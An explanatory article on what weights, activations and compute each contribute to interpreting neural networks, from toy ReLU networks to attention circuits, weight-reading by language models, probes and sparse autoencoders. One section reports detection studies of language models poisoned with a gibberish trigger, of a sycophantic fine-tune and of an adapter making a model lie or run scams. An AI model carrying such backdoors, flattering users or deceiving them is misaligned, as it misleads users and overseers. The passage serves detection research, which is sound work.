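# What access to weights, activations and compute each contributes to interpreting a neural network

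## What are weights, activations and compute, and how do they fit together?

A neural network is a mathematical function built from a very large number of simple operations. It takes in numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph or the codes for a piece of text, and multiplies, adds and thresholds them through a series of layers to produce other numbers. Engineers choose the general plan, and an automatic training process adjusts the network's internal numbers until its outputs fit a large body of examples. The trained network can work very well without anyone knowing how. Interpretability is the field of research that tries to explain how neural networks work.

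Researchers who interpret a neural network use its weights, the activations it produces for a particular input, and compute, meaning the computing power to run it. A person may have some of these without the others when the model belongs to somebody else or is too large for their machine. The distinction is easy to miss because anyone who downloads a model onto a powerful enough machine has all three.

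Weights, or parameters, are the numbers set by training. After training, the same values are used for every input. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an online copy of a state law on large AI developers, defines a model weight as a numerical parameter that training adjusts and that helps determine how inputs become outputs. Weights are stored in a file that is easy to copy, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that nobody can recall them after a public release.

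A file of weights is a list of numbers, and using it requires knowing the model's architecture, which specifies what each weight multiplies and in what order. That is why *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) counts a model as open-weight only if its developer also supplies a full description of the architecture and enough code to run the model on any input. People can use a closed model only through its owner's servers.

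Activations are the intermediate numbers a network computes while processing one input. A single run from the first layer to the output is called a forward pass. A different input produces different activations, but the weights stay the same. The software discards activations once they are no longer needed for the run, unless it is set to save them.

### Inside a language model

Language models, the networks behind chatbots, receive text as tokens, which are short runs of adjacent letters. Dobriban (2025), in *Statistical Methods in Generative AI*, gives the example of "encoded", which might reach a model as "en", "code" and "d". The model looks up a vector (an ordered list of numbers) for each token and sends it through the layers. In the transformer, the architecture behind today's chatbots, a layer does not replace the vector. It reads the vector, works something out and adds the result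 back in. The running total is the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the total after layer L as follows, leaving out some rescaling steps:

h(L) = h(0) + the sum, over layers k = 1 to L, of [Attn(k) + MLP(k)]

Here h(0) is the token's starting vector. Attn(k) is the contribution of layer k's attention step, which brings in information from other tokens, and MLP(k) is the contribution of its feed-forward step, which handles each token separately. Because the final vector is the sum of these pieces, a researcher can ask how much of it came from each.

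After the last layer, one more matrix of weights converts the vector into logits, which are raw scores for every token in the vocabulary (*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, 2024). The softmax function turns those scores into probabilities, and the software draws the next token from them. The model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) has 32 layers and a residual stream 4,096 numbers wide, so saving the stream once per layer gives 131,072 numbers for a single token, not counting the activations inside each layer.

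### What counts as interpreting a network

A summary of behaviour ("it answers in French when the question is in French") is useful, but it doesn't describe what happens inside the network. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, requires more of what it calls a mechanistic explanation. The explanation must identify particular components and show how they fit together, predict what the model will do on new examples, and hold up when someone edits those components. It covers only a stated behaviour over a stated range of inputs.

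Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) write in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* that an explanation needs a "what", the algorithm, and a "where", the part of the network that carries it out. The remaining step is to show that this part produces the output. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) connects that step to a philosophical account of causes, in which explaining something means finding what made the difference to it and being able to say what would have happened otherwise. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) adds that the explanation should concern the network itself and not the sampling method, so for a language model the thing to explain is the logits, more than the particular word sampled.

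### Two networks that compute the same function

Two networks small enough to work through by hand show how these demands differ. Both take two numbers, x1 and x2, as input and use ReLU, a common operation that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero.

Network A has two hidden units, which compute intermediate values between input and output. One computes ReLU(x1 − x2), the other computes ReLU(x2 − x1), and the output is their sum. When the inputs differ, one unit equals the larger input minus the smaller and the other equals zero, so A outputs the absolute difference between x1 and x2.

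Network B has one ReLU unit and one direct path that skips it. Its output is 2·ReLU(x1 − x2) − (x1 − x2). If x1 is larger, this equals 2(x1 − x2) − (x1 − x2), which is x1 − x2. If x2 is larger, the ReLU unit outputs zero, which leaves −(x1 − x2), or x2 − x1. So B also outputs the absolute difference.

| Input (x1, x2) | A: ReLU(x1 − x2) | A: ReLU(x2 − x1) | A's output | B: ReLU(x1 − x2) | B: direct path, x1 − x2 | B's output |
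|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 + 0 = 1 | 1 | 1 | 2·1 − 1 = 1 |
| (1, 3) | 0 | 2 | 0 + 2 = 2 | 0 | −2 | 2·0 − (−2) = 2 |

Suppose an investigator sees only outputs. The two runs give 1 and 2, which fit both the absolute difference and x1 + x2 − 2. A third query, (5, 5), rules out the second formula, which gives 8 instead of 0. More queries narrow down the function further, but they cannot distinguish A from B, because the two give the same output for every input.

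Queries alone can be enough to describe the function a network computes. In *Computation, not weight access*, Liu and Yang (2026) trained small networks on simulated patient records, most of them with one hidden relationship planted in the data, and asked OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra to find it. When Astra could run calculations, it recovered the relationship in all 39 runs, on networks of up to 38,401 weights. It had the weights in 27 of those runs and could only query the network's predictions in the other 12. But queries are not enough to determine how a network gets its answers. Barez and colleagues point out that two models with identical behaviour may work quite differently, one by a robust method and the other by a brittle shortcut that fails on unfamiliar inputs.

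With the activations, the investigator can see which of A's units produced each output. On (2, 1), the first unit's value is 1 and the second's is 0, so the output came from the first unit. On (1, 3), it came from the second. B's activations look different from A's because one of them is negative, which a ReLU unit can't produce. But the activations cover only the inputs somebody ran, so they don't show what A's second unit would do on (5, 5). They also don't show how B combines its two values. If both values are 1 and the output is 1, B could be averaging them or multiplying them.

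The weights supply the missing rule. A's first unit multiplies x1 by 1 and x2 by −1, its second multiplies them by −1 and 1, and the output adds the two units with weight 1 each. From those six numbers and the wiring, anyone can derive what A does on every input, including untested ones. In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, Ahmed (2026) likens this kind of work to reading a program rather than observing a computation.

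Working out what B computes requires its wiring as well as its weights. If we keep B's weights but wrongly apply ReLU to the direct path too, the formula becomes ReLU(x1 − x2), which gives 0 on (1, 3), where B gives 2. Deriving the rule by cases is easy only because the example is tiny. Each ReLU unit is either on or off, so a network with n of them has up to 2^n combinations to consider, too many to list once n reaches a few hundred.

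Networks with different weights can also perform the same computation. Doubling the weights going into A's first unit and halving the weight coming out leaves every output the same. Liu and Yang made a similar change to two of their networks, reordering the hidden units and flipping the signs of half of them, which altered the list of weights but not the function. Astra reported the same relationships afterward, at nearly the same strengths (from 2.35 to 2.44 in one network and from 1.72 to 1.71 in the other).

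### Removing a unit

Intervention separates A from B most directly. If we run both networks on (2, 1) again but force the unit ReLU(x1 − x2) to zero and compute the rest as usual, A outputs 0 + 0 = 0 and B outputs 2·0 − 1 = −1. The unit supplied the whole answer in A, whereas in B it corrected a direct path that gets the sign wrong on its own.

Barez and colleagues describe two tests of this sort. A component is necessary for a behaviour if removing it damages the behaviour, and sufficient if it reproduces the behaviour when everything else is out of action. On (2, 1) the unit is necessary in both networks. It is sufficient only in A, where it gives the correct 1 by itself. B's unit alone gives 2. The choice of input matters a good deal here. On (1, 3) the unit already sits at zero, so removing it changes nothing, and both networks still output 2. An investigator who tested only that input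 would conclude that the unit is idle. (Setting a value to zero is the crudest intervention. Activation patching instead copies in a value from a different run.)

More than one explanation can pass such a test. Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. The network was small enough for them to check every candidate explanation, and they found many sub-networks that each computed XOR perfectly, with several valid readings of any given sub-network. They also started from two different algorithms and found that both matched the network perfectly under intervention, each in more than one place. In large models, explanations are also partial. According to Barez and colleagues, a circuit, which is a set of connected components that researchers propose as the mechanism behind a behaviour,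 typically accounts for 60–80% of the variation in that behaviour. Interventions therefore seem to be a good way to eliminate wrong explanations, but a much weaker way to prove that a surviving one is unique or complete.

### How the pieces depend on one another

The removal test required access to the activations, but also the remaining weights and more compute, because it changed a value partway through a run and then computed everything downstream of it. In general, a forward pass uses compute to combine the weights with an input and produce activations, the last of which are the logits.

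Anyone with the weights, the architecture and enough compute can produce the activations for any input and change them while the network runs. A researcher who lacks either the weights or enough compute can't run the network, but can still study activations that someone else has saved. Those cover only the inputs that person chose to run and the layers they chose to save.

### Levels of access

Researchers and auditors usually sort outside access to a model into three levels, using terms from software testing. Black-box access lets a person choose inputs and see the outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal values, such as the probabilities of the possible next tokens or the activations at certain layers. White-box access lets a person inspect and alter everything inside, including weights, activations and gradients (numbers that measure how much a result would change if an internal value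 changed slightly). In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), each level includes the one before it. In the toy example, black-box access gives the output columns of the table, grey-box access might add the columns for the units, and only white-box access guarantees both the rule and the removal test.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) contains the best-known version of this scheme. It also describes "de facto white-box" access, in which an outsider can run any analysis on a model but cannot copy its weights, so using the weights does not require possessing them.

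Papers define the access labels differently, and grey-box varies the most. Casper and colleagues place fine-tuning (training a model further on new data) beyond ordinary grey-box access, but Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) list fine-tuning on custom data as a grey-box method in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. For Dobriban, grey-box access may add only the probability of the output to black-box access. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), which covers investigations after something has gone wrong, applies the term to a company that runs its business on another firm's model. The company has the server logs, the prompts and a record of the tools the model used, but cannot see the model's internals. Two investigators could therefore both truthfully report grey-box access to the same model even if only one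 had seen its activations.

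## Why are the weights needed, and what can be read from them alone?

Running a language model locally requires the weight file, the code for the architecture, a configuration file listing the model's dimensions and settings, and the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens and gives each token a number.

The weight file of a small language model that Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) trained for *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* leaves out several parts of the model's design. The shapes of the matrices in the file show that the model has four layers and a residual stream 768 numbers wide. Each layer has four attention matrices of 768 by 768 and two feed-forward matrices of 768 by 3,072, which makes about 7.1 million weights per layer and 28 million across the four layers. An embedding table, with a row of 768 numbers for each of 50,277 tokens, adds another 39 million. The number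 of attention heads can't be worked out from the file, because a 768-by-768 matrix looks the same whether the code splits it into six heads of 128, as it does here, or twelve of 64. The file also doesn't include the activation function, which is GELU, a smoother relative of ReLU, or the method for representing word order, which is a fixed formula with no trained numbers.

The tokenizer is needed to identify which token each row of the embedding table represents. Without it, row 31,000 is just a list of 768 numbers. A network paired with the wrong tokenizer will run without an error message and produce nonsense. The layout of each matrix must also be known, because conventions differ. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (Kundu, 2026) prints each matrix with one row per input, whereas PyTorch, a widely used software library, stores one row per output. The shape of a square matrix doesn't reveal which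 convention applies.

With all four pieces, a researcher can run the model on any text. A researcher can also use the weights to establish facts about a network without running it, and people have got quite far this way with very small language models.

### Reading an attention head from its matrices

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, worked out how to read attention heads in toy language models with at most two layers and no feed-forward steps. A head has two jobs. It selects which tokens in the text so far to draw on, and it carries information from them to the current token. Four weight matrices do this work: the query matrix W_Q, the key matrix W_K, the value matrix W_V and the output matrix W_O. Let x be the current token's residual-stream vector and y an earlier token's. Then, leaving out a scaling constant:

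score = (W_Q x) · (W_K y) = xᵀ (W_Qᵀ W_K) y

information carried over = (share of attention) × (W_O W_V) y

The softmax function turns the scores into shares of attention that add up to 1. The matrices act only through two products, W_Qᵀ W_K and W_O W_V, so these are the things to study. Each matrix alone is partly arbitrary, since doubling W_Q and halving W_K leaves every score the same.

The products still refer to coordinates of the residual stream, and those have no fixed meaning. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole stream, adjust every matrix that touches it to match, and get a model that behaves identically. Their solution is to extend each product until it begins and ends at tokens, whose identity the tokenizer fixes. The embedding matrix W_E turns a token into its starting vector, and the unembedding matrix W_U turns the final vector into logits. So

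W_Eᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K W_E

is a table with one entry for every pair of tokens, giving the score when the first attends to the second, and

W_U W_O W_V W_E

is a table of how far attending to each token raises or lowers the logit of every possible next token. Any rotation of the stream cancels out of both. In a one-layer model of this kind, and setting aside the handling of word order, the two tables for each head contain everything the model can do, together with W_U W_E, which covers the effect of the current token by itself (such as following "Barack" with "Obama").

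A head that copies is easy to spot in the second table. Suppose a model knew only two tokens, "cat" and "dog", and the table for one head came out like this:

| Change in the logit of | after attending to "cat" | after attending to "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| "cat" | +2 | 0 |
| "dog" | 0 | +2 |

Each token raises its own chance of coming next. A real vocabulary has around 50,000 tokens, so the table has about 2.5 billion entries, and Elhage and colleagues summarized it using eigenvalues. An eigenvector of the table is a blend of tokens. When the head attends to that blend, it scales the logits of the same blend, and the eigenvalue gives the size and sign of the effect. A random matrix has as many positive eigenvalues as negative ones, so a surplus of positive ones suggests copying. By this measure, 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model copied a lot, and inspecting the tables directly gave the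 same impression. Some of the copying was specific. The tokenizer has a single token for "Ralph" after a space but splits the name into "R" and "alph" without one, and some heads attend from an "R" back to the whole name and raise the logit of "alph".

The summary is strong evidence of copying but doesn't prove it. If the toy table had +4 and +3 in its "cat" row and −2 and −1 in its "dog" row, both eigenvalues, 1 and 2, would be positive, but attending to "dog" would lower the logit of "dog".

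We can also predict mistakes from the tables. A head might raise the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". The first table controls how strongly "in" or "at" attends to "keep", but the effect of that attention on the next token depends only on "keep". So the same head must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Elhage and colleagues often found errors of this kind, which would be hard to explain from the outputs alone.

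The method reaches its limits fairly quickly, though. The tables give the score for any pair of tokens, but the share of attention also depends on the other tokens in the text, because the softmax normalizes over all their scores. In a two-layer model, the vectors that reach the second layer include what the first layer's heads added, so there are many more matrix products to examine. Feed-forward steps are harder still, since they include an operation such as ReLU or GELU that doesn't reduce to multiplying matrices. Elhage and colleagues call their neglect of those steps a major weakness. They compare even their understanding of the one-layer model to understanding a large database, where the query algorithm is clear but nobody can hold all the contents in their head.

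### Splitting the weights into components

Parameter decomposition is an attempt to find better units than heads and neurons. It writes the weights as a sum of simpler pieces, only a few of which the network needs for any one input. The earliest version, according to *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025), flattened the whole network into one long list of numbers and learned components that added up to that list. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, judged it impractical because of its computing cost and its sensitivity to settings, and switched to splitting each weight matrix separately:

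W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each piece is a very simple matrix that measures how much of the direction v is in the incoming activations and adds that much of the direction u to the output.

There are infinitely many ways to split a matrix into pieces that add up to it, and the matrix alone gives no reason to prefer one. For example, the 2-by-2 matrix that leaves its input unchanged can be split into a piece that passes on the first number and a piece that passes on the second. It can also be split into a piece that passes on the average of the two numbers and a piece that passes on their difference from that average. If the network's inputs look like (1, 0) and (0, 1), the first split needs one piece per input and the second needs two. If they look like (1, 1) and (1, −1), the first split needs two pieces per input and the second needs one. *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli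 and Thai, 2026) makes the same objection in general form, arguing that weights don't specify which components the model uses.

For this reason the current methods aren't really weights-only methods. Bushnaq and colleagues' 2026 version trains a second network to predict, for each token of real text, which pieces the model needs. It then removes the pieces predicted to be unneeded in many combinations, including combinations chosen to do the most damage, and checks whether the output changes. This takes text and many forward passes.

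They applied it to the 67-million-weight model described above. Its 24 attention and feed-forward matrices became 38,912 pieces, of which about 10,000 ended up doing anything, and an average token used 205. Many pieces were active on recognisable categories of text, and some spanned several attention heads. The reconstruction is rough, however. When the researchers kept only the pieces that their method marked as needed, the model's prediction error rose from 2.71 to between 2.94 and 3.02, about the level the original had reached after 8 to 12% of its training. The split also survived only a limited search for damaging removals. After 20 steps of searching, the outputs had drifted moderately from the original's, and after 160 steps they bore little relation to them. (Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness to this test wouldn't be desirable anyway.)

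Whether Bushnaq and colleagues' method works on larger models is in dispute. Cao and colleagues tested it on single matrices from Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-3-8B, open-weight models with roughly 2 and 8 billion weights. They gave a judge four snippets of text on which a component was active and one snippet from a different component, and asked for the odd one out. Random guessing would score 20%. Bushnaq and colleagues' method scored 20% and 22%, while Cao and colleagues' own method, which ties every piece of the matrix to a pattern in the activations, scored 62% and 57%. The comparison may be harsh, because it was made by the designers of the rival method and tests a technique meant for whole networks on just one matrix at a time. Still, the improvement came from relying more heavily on activations.

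### Language models that read raw weights

For some years researchers have trained special-purpose networks to predict things about another network from its weights. *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviews the field, and *Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability* (Atkinson, 2024) describes much of the work on reading weights as recovering training settings and test performance. On 2 November 2026, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues reported in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* that a general-purpose language model could read weights with no special training. They gave GPT-6 Astra the weights of small game-playing networks as plain text and asked what each network had learned to play. Astra had no tools, so it couldn't run code or the networks. Given the 17,253 weights of one network, it answered Breakout with 99% confidence.

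Kundu, who repeated the study with Claude Opus 5.5, lists the results of all eight original experiments. Astra named all four games and the shape that each of three image generators draws. Other experiments in the report gave Astra much more than weights. The most widely quoted result is a repair that raised a small Qwen model's score on a set of maths problems from 7.9% to 48.1%, and for that Astra could run the model on practice problems. Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too*, argues for treating the reading of raw numbers separately from work done with code, which seems right. For questions about the function a network computes, calculation may matter more than weights, as Liu and Yang's results with patient-record networks suggested. Maier (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming*, adds that the experiments differ a lot in strength, with some resting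 on thousands of trials and others on three or four correct answers.

Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) at the Alan Turing Institute checked the claims in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*. They showed Astra the same four game networks three times each, and it named the game in 12 of 12 cases, as did Claude Opus 5.5. When they shuffled the numbers within each matrix, both models did no better than chance, so the answers came from the weights.

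The models' reading of these weights is less impressive than it sounds. The networks take in a 10-by-10 board with five labelled channels, for things like the player, moving objects and obstacles. That makes 500 inputs feeding 32 hidden units, so 16,000 of the 17,253 weights are in the first layer, and each belongs to a known square of the board. Goedecke (2026), in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, used a few lines of Python to colour each square by the size of its weights. Breakout's paddle appears as a line along the bottom, and Pac-Man's maze is recognisable. Goworek and colleagues explain that training never adjusts the weights of an input that is never active, so those weights stay near their small starting values and the first layer records where things appeared.

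They then trained networks on three games that weren't in the original study, including a version of Whac-A-Mole. Astra found the nine holes and named that game in all three runs, but didn't work out how it is played. The network whacks a mole with the "do nothing" action, which Astra took to be an action the player avoids. In another game, the player falls towards a spaceship that fires upwards, and Astra never identified the ship as the source of the hazards. In the third game, the player never leaves the middle row. In one of three runs, Astra reasoned that "up" and "down" had strong weights but couldn't be movements, and correctly concluded that they fire shots.

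Kundu's four Atari networks take the 128 bytes of the console's memory as input rather than a board, and all have the same shape. Claude Opus 5.5 still named three of the four games, getting 14 of 20 attempts right, perhaps helped by published lists of what each byte stores. It also correctly identified all 10 untrained networks. But when Kundu asked what data a network had learned from, Claude mostly gave the most likely answer. It said "English" in all 15 runs on three text models, though only one had learned from English.

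Weights are much easier to read when they contain a program to begin with. Takehi and colleagues had also asked Astra to write a Breakout network from scratch, one number at a time. Only 815 of its 20,486 weights are non-zero, and its units mostly act as on/off switches. Goworek and colleagues asked Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 to translate that network back into Python. The models could analyse the weights with code but could not run the network. Both models' programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states that the team tested. Networks trained in the ordinary way are less tidy, with nearly all their weights non-zero and most of them small.

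For safety work, the important question is whether hidden behaviour can be found by reading the weights alone. Goworek and colleagues trained small language models with 190 million weights and poisoned some of them so that a trigger word would make them produce gibberish. Astra could open the weight files as text but could not run code. When told that one of two models was poisoned, it picked the right one in all 10 runs if the poison had been present throughout training, and in 7 of 10 if the poison came only at the end. Random guessing would get at least 7 of 10 right about one time in six.

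Astra never found the trigger. In the 10 successful runs, it noticed that the embeddings of a few rarely used tokens had been trained in one model but not in the other, and it took those tokens to be the trigger, though they were probably just part of the gibberish. In a test on adapters (small add-ons that change a model's behaviour), Astra also had partial success. It picked out the adapter that made a model lie or run scams in 23 of 32 cases, better than chance, but couldn't describe what that adapter did.

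One of the original experiments compares weights with activations. Takehi and colleagues asked Astra which of two fine-tuned models was sycophantic, meaning that it tells users what they want to hear. Astra failed all four times from weights alone, but got all three pairs right when it could also see attention patterns on prompts it chose. In Kundu's experiments, however, Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded from weights alone in all six runs, though on different models and with the embedding table and vocabulary supplied. So a reader can find the answer in the weights, at least when it can connect them to words.

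### Questions that depend on data

*Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming* (Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani, 2026) measured more systematically which questions a language model can answer from weights. Its Weight Engineering Benchmark (WEBench) has 210 tasks in which a language model must inspect, repair, compress, merge or build small networks. Astra received a task statement and the weight files. It could write and run analysis programs, but it could run a network at most 50 times and couldn't train anything or compute activations in its own code. It passed 1,218 of 1,461 scored attempts, divided as follows.

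| What determines the right answer | Passed | Scored | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weights alone | 448 | 448 | 100% |
| The weights plus a statistical assumption given in the task | 256 | 271 | 94% |
| The network's behaviour on real data that Astra didn't receive | 514 | 742 | 69% |

The perfect score includes some hard problems. In one family, each network contains six counters, and the task is to say after how many steps each output starts to repeat. Two counters with periods of 4 and 6 line up every 12 steps, but with six counters the answer can exceed ten trillion. A permitted run covers only 1,024 steps, which is far too short to show such a repeat. Astra read the periods from the weights, combined them with the Chinese remainder theorem (a standard result about remainders), and passed all 20 instances without running the network.

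In one task it failed, Astra had to rewrite the last layer of a photo classifier so that two similar dog breeds would count as one class. It averaged the two breeds' weights, which failed on all ten networks. A photograph shows only one of the two breeds, so the averaged weights give it a lower score than that breed's own weights would, and another class can win. Taking the larger of each pair of weights works on eight of the ten. When the researchers told Astra that the numbers entering that layer are never negative, it found this rule by itself and passed eight.

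The 69% is not quite a measure of how much information the weights lack, because Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani counted a miss as a failure only if they had a working solution for that instance within the rules. Every one of the 228 failures in the bottom row was therefore avoidable without the hidden data. Another 149 misses had no known solution, and if information was missing anywhere, it was probably there. They also ran newer models on a selection of the tasks where Astra had done worst. On 15 attempts involving unseen photographs, Astra had passed 1 and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra passed 14. Selecting Astra's worst results explains some of that gain, but hardly all of it.

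Weight files contain traces of the training data, which is part of the reason a solution can exist. Many image networks store the average and spread of certain activations to use when rescaling those activations later. In one task, a camera deletes some of the colour values in every photograph, and Astra had to adapt a classifier to such photographs without seeing any. It used the 96 stored spreads to work out how neighbouring colour values vary together in the training photographs, filled in the missing values accordingly, and passed 49 of 50 instances.

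The weights determine what a network does with any given photograph, but not which photographs people will give it. Claims such as "this classifier is right 90% of the time" or "this component is hardly ever used" depend on both, so the weights alone can't establish them. Stored statistics help only if future inputs resemble the training data. Running the network on realistic inputs should help, and WEBench offers some evidence that it does. When the answer depended on unseen data, Astra failed 41% of the time if it never ran the network and 20% if it ran it at least once. The tasks in those two groups differed, so the runs may not have caused the difference.

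### Unlabelled units, shared units and size

Reordering hidden units changes the weight file but not the function, as in Liu and Yang's test. The 32 units of a single layer can be arranged in 32! orders, or about 3 × 10³⁵. (The Turing Institute's shuffling moved individual numbers instead, which destroyed the function.) Reordering doesn't seem to stop a reader who can calculate. WEBench includes hand-built networks whose units the generator reordered and rescaled to hide the design, and Astra passed every instance that used hand-built weights.

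Labels from outside the weights probably matter more when the weights are read without calculation. The clearest successes at reading raw numbers came at the edges of a network, where such labels exist. Units in the middle have nothing comparable. In the game networks, each first-layer weight belonged to a known square of the board, and in the poisoned model, each row of the embedding table belonged to a known token.

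Those middle units may not each represent a single thing, either. A network can represent more concepts than it has units by giving each concept its own combination of units and letting the combinations overlap, which researchers call superposition. Bushnaq and colleagues cite a toy construction that fits 64 separate circuits into layers only 21 units wide, which works because only one circuit is active at a time. Someone who looked at one unit's weights would see the sum of several unrelated jobs, and which of those jobs occur together also depends on the inputs.

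Finally, nearly all the successes are on small networks. The trained networks in WEBench have at most about 400,000 weights. Kundu printed weights as text for Claude and found that even the most compact format took about 2.6 tokens per weight. At that rate, a model with 8 billion weights would take about 21 billion tokens. To study the weights of a model that size, a researcher needs a machine with enough memory to hold them and programs that pick out the small part worth reading.

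## What do the activations for a particular input add?

The activations for one input show which units were active, what each layer added to the residual stream, and how early the final answer appeared there.

A researcher can record or alter activations by attaching a few lines of code, called a hook, to a layer. According to PyTorch's documentation for *torch.nn.modules.module.register_module_forward_hook*, a forward hook runs every time a layer has computed its output. The hook receives the layer's input and output and can copy either one. If it returns a value, the rest of the model uses that value in place of the layer's output.

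The researcher also has to choose where in a layer to read activations. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) reads them from Google's Gemma 3 models at three places in every layer: the outputs of the attention heads, the output of the feed-forward step and the residual stream after both.

### Recreating activations from a transcript

Anyone with the weights can recreate the activations later from a log of the conversation. A chatbot writes its reply one token at a time, but a replay can process the prompt and the finished reply together in a single pass, because each token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it. The replay doesn't need the random numbers used in sampling, since the log already contains the sampled tokens. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) uses this to check whether a company is running the model it advertises.

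The log has to be exact, though. It must include any hidden instructions from the developer and any hidden reasoning, because the attention steps for all later tokens can draw on them. It should also record the tokens and not only the text, since the same word can be split in more than one way. And the replay must use the same version of the weights at the same numerical precision. Companies often save memory by storing weights with fewer bits, which is called quantization, and this changes the activations noticeably. Karvonen and colleagues compressed activations into short fingerprints and used them to tell a 4-bit copy of a model from the original. With only two tokens of output, they reached an AUROC above 0.999. (AUROC measures how well a detector separates two classes. Chance is 0.5 and perfect is 1.0.)

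As Karvonen and colleagues point out, a successful replay shows that the text and the activations belong together, but not that the model's sampling produced the text. A person could type a reply, run it through the model and save genuine activations for it.

Even an exact replay usually differs slightly from the original run. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions matters. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. According to Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, the main cause on busy servers is that the number of requests processed together keeps changing, which changes the order in which the software adds numbers. *Vosti* (2026) adds other causes, such as splitting a long prompt into chunks.

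Tiny differences can change which of two nearly tied tokens is chosen, after which the texts diverge. In *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), four of 20 repeated runs of a fixed model didn't match the first run token for token. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes the problem as especially bad in reasoning models, where an early rounding difference can lead to a different chain of thought. A replay avoids this divergence because the log fixes every token. The remaining noise seems to be small, since the fingerprints picked out a 4-bit copy so reliably.

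### The logit lens

Once saved, an activation is just a list of numbers. The logit lens turns it into words by treating it as though it were the model's final vector:

1. Save the residual stream at some layer, for one token.
2. Apply the model's final rescaling step and multiply by the unembedding matrix to get logits.
3. List the tokens with the highest logits.

Suppose a residual stream is two numbers wide and we ignore the rescaling. The unembedding matrix has the row (2, 0) for "Paris" and (1, 1) for "Rome". If the stream is (1, 3) after an early layer, the logits are 2 for "Paris" and 4 for "Rome". If it is (5, 2) after a later layer, they are 10 and 7. The leading candidate changed from "Rome" to "Paris" between the two layers, which the output alone would not show.

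The logit lens requires one part of the weights, the unembedding matrix, as well as the activations. It can only translate activations into single tokens, and earlier layers may not store information in the format that the last layer uses. A variant called the tuned lens learns a correction for each layer.

Results from testing the lens depend heavily on the model used. Researchers often test whether a method can find a known quirk in "model organisms", models deliberately trained to have one. *How to Train Your Model Organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) compared 19 such models with harmless quirks installed in different ways. The lens recovered the quirk better in models that scored higher on tests of general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76) and conversation (0.61). The lens may therefore do poorly because training damaged the model, even if it would work on an ordinary one.

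### Linear probes

A linear probe tests whether activations contain one particular property. To find out whether they distinguish true statements from false ones, a researcher collects statements of both kinds, runs the model on each and saves the vector h at one layer. The next step is to fit a list of numbers w and a constant b so that

p = σ(w·h + b)

is close to 1 for true statements and close to 0 for false ones. Here w·h multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. With w = (2, −1) and b = −1, the vector (2, 1) gives σ(2), or about 0.88, and (0, 1) gives σ(−2), or about 0.12. The researcher then measures accuracy on statements that played no part in the fitting.

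A complicated probe might learn the task itself instead of finding the answer in the activations. Two safeguards are to keep the probe simple and to train the same probe on randomly assigned labels to see whether it does nearly as well.

Fitting a probe requires saved activations and labels, but not the model's weights. Barez and colleagues describe the years from 2016 to 2019 as the heyday of this work, when researchers used probes to show that various layers contained information such as sentence length and grammatical categories. Probes are still a sensible starting point. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Google DeepMind's interpretability team recommends trying probes and other simple methods first and designing new ones only when those fail.

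### Sparse autoencoders

Somebody has to suspect a property before they can collect labels for it. Sparse autoencoders don't need labels. They try to separate the overlapping concepts of superposition by rewriting each activation as a combination of a few directions from a very large dictionary. McDougall and colleagues use these equations, where x is the activation:

f = JumpReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

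x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of non-zero entries in f)

The encoder, W_enc and b_enc, gives each dictionary direction a score. JumpReLU keeps a score unchanged if it is above a learned threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. The decoder multiplies each direction by its score and adds the results to get x̂, an approximation of x. Training minimizes the squared error plus a penalty of λ for each direction with a nonzero score. All of these weights belong to the autoencoder, so training it requires many of the model's activations but none of the model's weights.

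For example, suppose a dictionary for two-dimensional activations has three directions, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). If each score is the dot product of the activation and a direction, b_enc and b_dec are zero, and every threshold is 4.5, then x = (3, 4) has scores of 3, 4 and 5. Only the third score exceeds the threshold, and 5 × (0.6, 0.8) reconstructs (3, 4) exactly, with a loss of λ. The sum 3 × (1, 0) + 4 × (0, 1) also equals (3, 4), but it uses two directions, so its loss would be 2λ. If activations like (3, 4) are common, training therefore favours having a separate direction for them.

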